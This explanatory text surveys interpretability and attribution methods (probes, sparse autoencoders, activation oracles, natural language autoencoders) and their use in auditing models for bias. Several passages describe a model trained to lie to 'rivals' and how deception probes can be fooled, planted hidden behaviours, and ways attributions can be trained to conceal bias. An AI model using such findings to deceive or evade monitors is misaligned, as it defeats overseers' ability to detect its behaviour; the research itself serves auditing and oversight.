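The quickest way to choose the weights is to subtract the men's average activation from the women's, a method called difference of means. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for women and (1, 0) for men. The weights would then be (2, 1), and a new applicant's activation of (2, 2) would score 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 0.5), scores 4.5, so a probe with a threshold of 4.5 would classify the applicant as a woman.

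Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and searches for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖².

The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Logistic regression can use combinations that difference of means misses, such as two numbers whose noise cancels out. But it can also fit chance patterns, because if each activation has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can separate almost any 700 examples perfectly, even with random labels. The investigator therefore judges the probe only on the 300 test activations, usually by its AUROC.

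### The logit lens

Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples, the logit lens needs no training because it reuses part of the model. In its last step, the model multiplies the final activation by a large table of numbers, W, to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies an earlier layer's activation, h, by the same table to get Wh, and the investigator looks at which tokens score highest.

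In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it on sentences that pair an object with an unusual colour, such as purple broccoli. At each layer, they subtracted the score for "green" from the score for "purple". A positive difference suggests that the activation contains the colour given in the sentence and not just broccoli's usual colour.

The logit lens can only return single tokens, so it is better at revealing a concept like "purple" than one like "this applicant probably grew up abroad". It also reads early layers with a table that the model uses only at the end, and those layers may store information in a form that the table does not convert into the right words.

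### Sparse autoencoders

An investigator who trains a probe for gender will not discover that the model also responds to religion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being told which ones to find. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In a common version,

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec,

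where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Each column of W_dec is the direction in which one feature changes the activation. For example, an activation might be 0.8 times feature 12 plus 0.3 times feature 4,071, plus a few others. This can work if, as many researchers believe, models use overlapping representations to encode more concepts than an activation has numbers.

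Nothing in this loss requires the features to be interpretable, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone has to label each feature afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what actually activates the feature, and it can fail on new kinds of text. SAEs also miss some concepts unpredictably, so the absence of a gender feature is weak evidence that the model does not represent gender.

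### Activation oracles

Patchscopes, the method that Gong and colleagues tested, gets a model to describe an activation in words. For example, the investigator takes the activation for "broccoli" from one prompt and uses it to replace the activation for x in a second prompt, which asks whether the colour of x is green or purple. The model then completes the answer. This requires no training, but the model has not practised the task.

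Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do it. An activation oracle receives a question along with some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one of the target model's activations, vᵢ, to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at each placeholder:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖.

Dividing by ‖vᵢ‖ and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ gives the two activations the same length, so neither swamps the other.

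Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target model had followed a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that instruction. In others, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. They then applied the oracles to models with secrets that the training examples did not cover, and the oracles revealed some of those secrets.

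The wording of a question can affect an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian may guess a likely answer from the question rather than the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

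Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, designed a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an autoencoder that uses English text where an SAE uses a list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser V receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description z of up to a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor R, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, receives the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both train to minimise the average of

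‖h − R(z)‖².

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, because it has a target to predict. The verbaliser is harder to train, because its output consists of separate words and the software cannot adjust a word slightly to see whether the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. For their publicly released versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns the reward

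r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖².

Training then makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

Starting this process from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text snippets cut off at random points and guess which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained both parts on these guesses, paired with the target model's activations. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned from Claude.

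The fraction of variance explained measures how well the activations are reconstructed. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. For three Claude models, it rose from 0.3–0.4 at the start of training to 0.6–0.8 at the end.

### Reading and intervening

All these methods analyse an activation that the model has already computed, so they don't change its answer. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ tracking income and h₂ tracking gender, and the later layers compute the approval score as 0.5h₁ + 0h₂. A probe could read gender from h₂ with an AUROC of 1, even though gender has no effect on the decision. A decodable property may be left over from processing the text, or the model may use it only for something else, such as choosing pronouns.

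To find out whether the model uses the information, an investigator has to change it and let the model continue. In steering, the investigator adds a chosen direction to the activation, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In patching, the investigator replaces the activation with one from another run, such as a run on an otherwise identical loan application from a man instead of a woman. If the decision changes, something in the activation affected it.

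Šekrst and Geld describe an intervention of this kind on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and a feature associated with Texas became active as it produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic then suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not contributed to the answer, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

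Researchers can also steer a model by editing an NLA's descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though only about half of the attempts worked. In another experiment, they edited descriptions that said even numbers were rewarded to say that even numbers were penalised, and the model produced odd numbers more often.

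Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that it shows the model had a belief about rewards. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded to it as it would to a new instruction. Interventions can also miss a real causal connection. If the model stores an applicant's gender in two places and the investigator changes only one, the decision may stay the same. Steering too strongly can push the activations far outside their normal range, where a change in the answer is weak evidence about ordinary behaviour.

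Readings may also be a poor guide to what a model would do with a different prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor judges whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor sees the transcript and can use SAEs or activation oracles, but it cannot intervene. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite a test of this question in which several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with another prompt.

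### Control tasks

Even the claim that a property is decodable needs some care, because the probe may have learned to work it out for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat", for example, always had the same meaningless label wherever it appeared. The model cannot have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising the label of each one. They define

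selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe predicted the correct part of speech for 97.2% of words and the correct random label for 71.2%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe, a small neural network with a layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its part-of-speech accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could memorise almost any set of labels. Cutting the layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2%. Results like these are one reason most probes in current research are linear.

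*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The control task therefore rewards memorising each word's label, so it differs from the real task in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

A more serious problem for finding bias is that a probe can have high selectivity even if it detects a correlated property instead of the intended one. If most of the women in the training applications are nurses and most of the men are engineers, a probe could predict gender well by detecting occupation, and a comparison with random labels would not reveal this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode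 the intended property.

An investigator can test for a suspected shortcut with a control that preserves only that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will help when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes beat the control by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for another. For the loan applications, the investigator would shuffle the gender labels among people with the same occupation.

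### When one probe fits two labels

Some shortcuts are impossible to detect from the training data because two properties coincide in every example. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and shows how it can mislead people who use probes to look for deception.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit t, either 0 or 1, and then someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give the answer a that the game prescribes, which is the truth for an ally (a = t) and the opposite for a rival (a = 1 − t).

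Suppose an investigator trains a truth probe only on the ally cases, because the model is expected to be honest in them. The labels for truth (t) and the prescribed answer (a) are identical in those cases, so training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same data and produce the same weights. The investigator therefore has equal grounds for calling the result a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

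The names matter when the investigator applies the probe to rivals. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival case in which the true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one in which it is 0. Ignoring ties, the probe's AUROC as a truth probe is

P(s₁ > s₀).

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so the same probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is

P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − P(s₁ > s₀).

The two AUROCs therefore sum to one, and this still holds when there are ties if each tie counts as half. If the probe's AUROC is 0.1 for truth, it must be 0.9 for the prescribed answer, regardless of the model's internals.

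Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to play the game by rewarding it for lying to rivals and telling allies the truth. After training, it lied to rivals in every test case. Each prompt specified a new pair of letters to stand for 0 and 1, which kept the answer separate from the symbol that expressed it. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival cases, averaged over three training runs. The low score did not mean that the model had erased or hidden the truth, because a probe trained on a mixture of ally and rival cases, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

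The probe trained on the mixture cannot be relying only on a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and whether the speaker is a rival. The true bit equals the prescribed answer in one situation and its opposite in the other, so no such sum separates the cases correctly. The activations must therefore contain information about the bit beyond these two facts.

Training on ally cases does not always produce an inverted probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B both scored perfectly on ally cases, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The second was trained under a different system prompt. Good performance in honest cases therefore does not guarantee what a probe will measure in deceptive ones.

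Jayabahu is careful not to overstate the 1.000 result. The mixed training set was about twice as large and included labelled lies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. A developer whose model has never been caught lying may have no labelled lies to train on. The main experiments use a single game with one-token answers, and because the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on mixed cases performed at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests it was not reading a copy. However, none of the models lied reliably in that version.

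The mixed probe could read the bit, but steering Gemma along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of the model that lied because of an instruction, the ally-trained probe had a larger effect on the answers, although it was worse at detecting truth.

The same ambiguity could affect a search for bias. If the model rejected every woman and approved every man in the probe's training set, the probe might detect either gender or the coming decision. Testing it on approved women and rejected men would show which, if the investigator can find such cases.

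### Descriptions coloured by the describing model

Unlike a probe, which returns a score, an activation verbaliser returns sentences. These can include information that was never in the activation, because the verbaliser is itself a language model with its own knowledge and learned associations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether earlier tests of verbalisers required the activations. In one test, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. The researchers gave an ordinary copy of the target model the text instead of the activations and asked it the same questions. The Llama copy was right 64% of the time, the same as a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations. The Ministral copy did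 better than the verbaliser, at 68% against 61%. The verbalisers might therefore have recovered the text from the activations and answered from their own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser facts that the target model lacked, it attributed answers based on those facts to the target.

Gong and colleagues tested directly how much the describing model's associations influence its answers. They wrote sentences that gave an object or person an attribute contrary to the model's associations, such as a purple broccoli. They then copied the activation into a question that offered that attribute and the one the model usually associates with the object or person, and counted how often Patchscopes gave the attribute from the sentence. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of attribute. For gender, for instance, the choice was between "he" and "she" for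 a name, an occupation, a degree subject or a personal characteristic. For culture, the attribute was a person's country or religion.

| Attribute | Patchscopes names the attribute in the sentence | With Gong and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23% to 48% | 49% to 73% |
| Gender | 0% to 35% | 46% to 76% |
| Culture | 10% to 46% | 40% to 74% |
| Age | 50% to 67% | 50% to 78% |

*Ranges across the four models, when the question offers two options.*

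Choosing between the two options at random would be right 50% of the time. Every model did worse than that on gender, and Llama 3 8B never named the gender in the sentence. An investigator using Patchscopes to check a hiring model for stereotypes could get a stereotyped answer that came from the describing step, even when the activation contained the opposite.

Some of these failures may have other causes. An activation from the wrong layer might not contain the attribute, and Gong and colleagues use the logit lens partly to choose a better layer. They also tried to estimate how much the model's expectations matter by comparing objects with strong and weak colour associations. Accuracy was 18.84% lower on average for objects with strong associations, but the comparison covers only colour and the two groups contain different objects.

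Their correction asks the same question a second time with the word "broccoli" in place of the activation, so that the answer reflects only what the model expects. It then subtracts those expectations from the logits:

corrected = (1 + α) × (logits with the activation) − α × (logits with the word).

The correction raised the rates for most models and attributes. However, the main tests include only cases in which the unexpected answer is correct, so a correction that favoured unexpected answers too strongly would also do well. An investigator would also need to test it on cases in which the expected answer is correct, such as green broccoli.

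### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

NLAs have a check that Patchscopes lacks, in which the reconstructor has to recover the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful recovery shows only that the description identifies the activation. Suppose the verbaliser described every text about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it could recover the activations perfectly even though every description was false.

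*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that came surprisingly close to this. The researchers asked Claude for false descriptions of texts and used them to start the training of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. After reinforcement learning, the resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one that started from ordinary descriptions. Yet 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. It may have done so well at reconstruction partly because Claude usually quoted the last word correctly even when told to lie, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction. The ordinary NLA was also inaccurate, and its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. These results come from a small model with little training data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about a text's theme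 being true, though only 24% of those about specific details were.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For a sentence saying that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA gave three different invented names. But the descriptions also contained a good deal of real information. A separate language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered about 79% to 86% of questions about topic, sentiment and grammar. Some unsupported claims might also correctly describe what the model being explained expected to come next, which the text alone cannot confirm.

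Lek and colleagues also found a limit on what the training can reward. Suppose activations have length 1, and let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. The reconstructor's lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

A description reduces the reconstruction error only if it shifts μ, the average of the activations that fit it. For example, an activation might be equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A true description of "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but left and right cancel out, so μ is zero and the error stays at 2, the same as with no description. The verbaliser therefore receives no reward for this information. Lek and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the description. The share of unsupported claims then grew less during training, although the new reward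 can still favour unsupported wording.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They found that an NLA's false claims usually fit the general theme of the text, and that claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also warn that the verbaliser might draw inferences that go beyond the activation, and that there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to a given claim. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends looking for themes rather than relying on single claims, and confirming findings by other methods. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens, so investigators usually apply the method to selected parts of a long transcript and may miss the part that matters.

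The descriptions may still do more than repeat the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period a book was written in. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when given the text. The verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so it could not draw on a larger model's knowledge, but its training may have taught it to guess such things.

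Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which another language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The rewards apply only to claims that the text can confirm or contradict. For example, the text can confirm an applicant's religion, but not the claim that the model rejected her because of it. To test that claim, an investigator would have to change the activation or the application and see whether the decision changes.

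## Experiments with attribution on known biases and planted text

An investigator who suspects that a particular word influences a model's output can swap the word, measure how much the output changes, and check whether an attribution method gave the word a matching score. Hate speech detection suits this check because the comments often name the group they are about. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran the check on 16 variants of attribution in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*.

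### Scores for the words that name a group

The comments came from two public collections and mentioned race (Black or white people), gender (women or men) or religion (Christians, Muslims or Jews). Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, because a slur is good evidence that a comment is toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read a whole text and assign it a label, on comments that people had labelled. They also tested three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by asking them whether each comment was toxic.

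They call the amount of bias in a single prediction its individual unfairness:

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

Here f is the probability of the label the model chose for the original comment x, and x′ is the same comment with another group's name. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic. The probability is 60% if the comment names Christians instead and 66% if it names Jews. The average for those two groups is 63%, so the individual unfairness is 7 percentage points.

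Sensitive token reliance is the attribution score of the word that names the group, or the score furthest from zero if several words do. If a method detects bias, comments with high reliance should also have high unfairness. Wang and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They calculated it separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. Even random scores would give an average slightly above zero, so the lowest values in the table mean little.

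| Method | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, combined by length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, combined by averaging | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, combined by length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, combined by averaging | 0.45 | 0.04 |
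| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

*Comments about race from the Civil Comments collection.*

Gradient methods score every number in a word's embedding, and the way these scores were combined into one score for the word made a big difference. If the scores are +3 and −3, their average is 0, as if the word had no effect. Their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 4.2. Length discards the direction of the effect, but this doesn't matter for individual unfairness, which has no direction.

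Kernel SHAP did badly despite the theorems behind Shapley values. It took 1.4 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, while occlusion took 4.2, which suggests that Kernel SHAP ran the model less than once per word. An estimate from so few runs can be far from the true Shapley value.

The correlations for Qwen3-4B are modest even for the best methods, and someone who already suspects a word can swap it and run the model once more. Attribution is more useful when the investigator can't list every relevant word. Wang and colleagues tested this for gender by looking only at the scores of five pronouns, while measuring unfairness with 222 words for each gender. The methods did almost as well as with the full list, though the investigator still had to suspect gender.

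### Attribution against a language model as judge

Asking a language model which predictions are biased would be easier than using attribution. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B made about comments mentioning race. They used attribution to flag the half of the predictions in which the word for the racial group had the largest gradient score. They also used two language models as judges: Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. They either asked the judge directly whether stereotypes had influenced the prediction, or asked it to list the words that had influenced the prediction most and flagged the prediction if the list included the group.

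| Detector | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-4B, asked directly | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | Not calculable |
| Qwen3-4B, asked for five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 0.051 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked for five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 0.092 |

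*Unfairness in percentage points.*

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged very few predictions, and those were less biased than the rest. The lists of five words are the fairest comparison for the gradient, because both flagged about half of the predictions. The lists separated biased from unbiased predictions to some extent, but much less sharply than the gradient did. Both judges are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

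The correlation is weak, at 0.194, despite the large gap between 5.02 and 0.09. One reason is that the correlation compares only predictions with the same group and label, while the gap also includes differences between groups and labels, such as those between toxic and non-toxic predictions. Both measures may also partly reflect the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain of its answer, swapping a word barely changes the probability, and the gradient of that probability is close to zero. The gradient method may therefore partly separate uncertain predictions from certain ones, whether or not race is the reason for the uncertainty.

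### Why the most faithful methods were not the best detectors

Wang and colleagues also measured each method's faithfulness in the usual way, by masking the highest-scoring words and seeing how far the model's probability fell. A larger fall, called higher comprehensiveness, is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. On BERT, DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the model's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness (16.08), but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Attention had a comprehensiveness of 4.50 and a correlation of 0.62. On Qwen3-4B, integrated gradients scored higher on comprehensiveness when combined by averaging (14.21) than by length (12.33), but averaging almost eliminated their ability to detect bias.

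Comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words in a comment, but detecting bias depends only on the score of the word for the group, so a method could rank "stupid" and "hate" perfectly and still give "Muslim" the wrong score. Comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing a word, while unfairness measures the effect of replacing it with another group's name. As in the loan example, these effects can differ.

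This result fits Madsen and colleagues' view that an attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular kind of change. Someone who wants to find bias should therefore choose a method by testing it on swaps between groups, rather than rely on its score on a general faithfulness benchmark.

### Choosing a fair model and training one

A developer who wants to release the fairest of several versions of a moderation model might pick the one with the lowest attributions for words like "Black" and "Muslim". Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of each BERT-type model, six of which used standard techniques for reducing bias, and with four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by their average reliance on sensitive words in 200 or 500 comments, then compared that ranking with one based on unfairness on separate test comments.

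No attribution method consistently did as well as simply measuring unfairness by swapping words in the same 200 or 500 comments. For the language models, word swapping ranked the versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so a score of 0.2 may mean different things in two versions. Comparing two comments within one model avoids this problem. Neither attribution nor word swapping did better than chance at predicting which version would have the most equal error rates across groups.

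Attributions were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on sensitive words to the usual training loss:

L = L_task + α L_debias

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose it to balance accuracy and fairness, and they credit this choice for their improvement over an earlier study that tuned the penalty for accuracy alone.

BERT missed toxic comments about Black people and toxic comments about white people at different rates. Penalising integrated gradients reduced this gap from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. Other measures also got worse. The accuracy gap between the two groups rose from 1.6 points to 3.3, even in the versions chosen to equalise accuracy.

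Adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped has similar trade-offs. It reduced BERT's individual unfairness for race from 3.17 points to 0.50, but widened the gap in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5. Combining it with a penalty on input-times-gradient scores reduced individual unfairness to 0.001, lower than either method achieved alone.

Penalising attributions might hide a model's bias instead of removing it, and developers can train a biased model so that its attributions don't show the bias. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test, for race only, on the BERT models they had trained with penalties. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods combined by length detected the remaining biased predictions about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially on models whose training had penalised attention. Integrated gradients also did somewhat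 worse when the penalty involved gradients.

The retest partly addresses the worry about hidden bias by suggesting that investigators use a different attribution method from the one the developer trained against. But Wang and colleagues selected these models for fairness, whereas a dishonest developer would select a model that kept its bias and passed the investigator's tests. Such a developer could also train against several methods at once.

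### Preferences that come from the method

A word can also get a high score because of its position in the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this effect by training BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on random strings of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and did no better than chance. If neither the model nor the attribution method was biased toward any position, the highest-scoring token should appear equally often in each of the 20 positions.

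Kamp and colleagues measured departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERT, plain gradients scored 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 for three kinds of random text, while LIME scored 0.15, 0.23 and 0.24. The largest departure was 0.66, for plain gradients on ModernBERT with strings of full stops and commas, where the top attribution scores were heavily concentrated at the start of the text. Integrated gradients spread their top scores more evenly over the positions in those strings, but gave them to full stops more often than to commas.

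Some of these preferences may come from the models. A model that has learned nothing about a task can still react more to the first token than to others because of its earlier training, and an attribution that reflects this is faithful. But the six methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of the preferences must come from the methods.

Standard faithfulness tests did not expose the methods' preference for certain positions. They scored almost every method near zero, because removing tokens hardly changed the output of a model that had learned nothing. Disagreement between methods was a better warning sign, since the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of model and random text.

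The preferences were still detectable on a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly. Each test text contained three sentences of the same kind, shown in all six orders, so a method with no preference should give each position the top score a third of the time. On BERT, the methods favoured the last sentence, especially when none of the sentences mentioned a cause. On ModernBERT, when the sentences did mention causes, the departure from an even spread ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

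An attribution method that favours the first few words could wrongly suggest bias, because names often come at the top of an application. The name could look important even if it doesn't affect the model's output. An investigator can check by moving the name to the end, or replacing it with a neutral word, and recalculating the attributions.

### Auditing models that refuse to answer

Many chatbots refuse to complete offensive sentences, so it is harder to learn by asking whether they associate those sentences with a particular group. In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used attribution to get around such refusals. They took 1,000 prejudiced statements, such as "Jews control the world", and replaced the group with a blank. When they asked directly for the missing group, Mistral 7B filled in some blanks, Llama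 3 repeated the prompt and Gemma 2 returned nothing.

They didn't need an answer, because an open model's probabilities for each possible group are available even if it would refuse to write one. For every group, they used Shapley values to calculate how much the descriptive words, such as "control the world", contributed to its probability. They converted the scores for each statement into shares that add up to 1, then averaged the shares over all the statements. A model with no preference among n groups would give each a share of 1/n. Dutta and colleagues measured the overall bias as

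Σ B(g) log [ B(g) / (1/n) ],

where B(g) is the average share of group g. This is zero if all the shares are equal and grows as they become less equal.

Jews were among the three groups with the highest shares in four of the five models. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 also associated the statements strongly with Muslims. Gemma 2 had higher scores for Jews and Muslims than the original Gemma. Llama 3 had the lowest overall bias.

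Dutta and colleagues had no independent measure of prejudice to compare with these results. They checked that the word "Holocaust" was associated most strongly with Jews, and that Federer, Nadal and Djokovic received similar scores on a question with several correct answers. They also found that the five models ranked in the same order on two sets of statements from different sources. These checks show that the scores are fairly consistent and reflect real associations.

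The Holocaust example also shows why the scores are hard to interpret. A model trained on a lot of historical text will have learned both whom the Holocaust targeted and that "control the world" is an old slander against Jews. It can therefore predict "Jews" for the blank without treating Jewish people any worse. To find out whether the association affects decisions, an investigator would have to run a counterfactual test, as Wang and colleagues did.

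### Recovering planted rules

A bias may depend on a combination of conditions, which scores for single words would not reveal. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) tested whether explainable AI (XAI) methods could recover these combinations as written rules. Sovrano gave five GPT and Llama models thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial it was, before explaining it. Software and a language model then measured the explanations' length, readability, tone and similar qualities.

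To plant a bias, Sovrano added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a secret condition. There were three levels of complexity:

- At the simplest level, the condition involved one property. The model wrote a single sentence about any topic rated 4 or lower for how common it was, and several paragraphs about the others.
- The next level combined two properties. The model wrote at length about topics that were uncommon and at least moderately positive, and described the most positive of these in a subjective, negative way.
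- The hardest level added a condition with gaps. The model wrote in convoluted language if a topic's rating for how many academic fields it spanned was 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4.

This gave 14 planted patterns to find, with each effect on a measured quality counted separately. Sovrano compared SHAP, which ranks the properties by importance, with RuleFit, which builds many decision trees and turns their branches into rules. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses the SHAP ranking to decide which properties to consider when building the trees and which rules to keep.

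| Level | SHAP: relevant property ranked first | RuleFit: exact rule ranked first | RuleSHAP: exact rule ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Two properties | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Condition with gaps | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

*Averages over five models, where 1 is perfect.*

SHAP had an easier task than RuleSHAP and plain decision trees because it only had to identify a property, not the range of ratings or the combination that mattered. It still failed more than half the time at every level. RuleSHAP found the exact rule for most of the simpler patterns but fewer than half of those at the hardest level, and plain decision trees found none.

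Exact matching makes RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit look larger than it is. A rule with a slightly different threshold counts as a failure, even if it applies to nearly the same topics. So Sovrano also measured how closely each method's top rule matched the topics that had triggered the instruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75.

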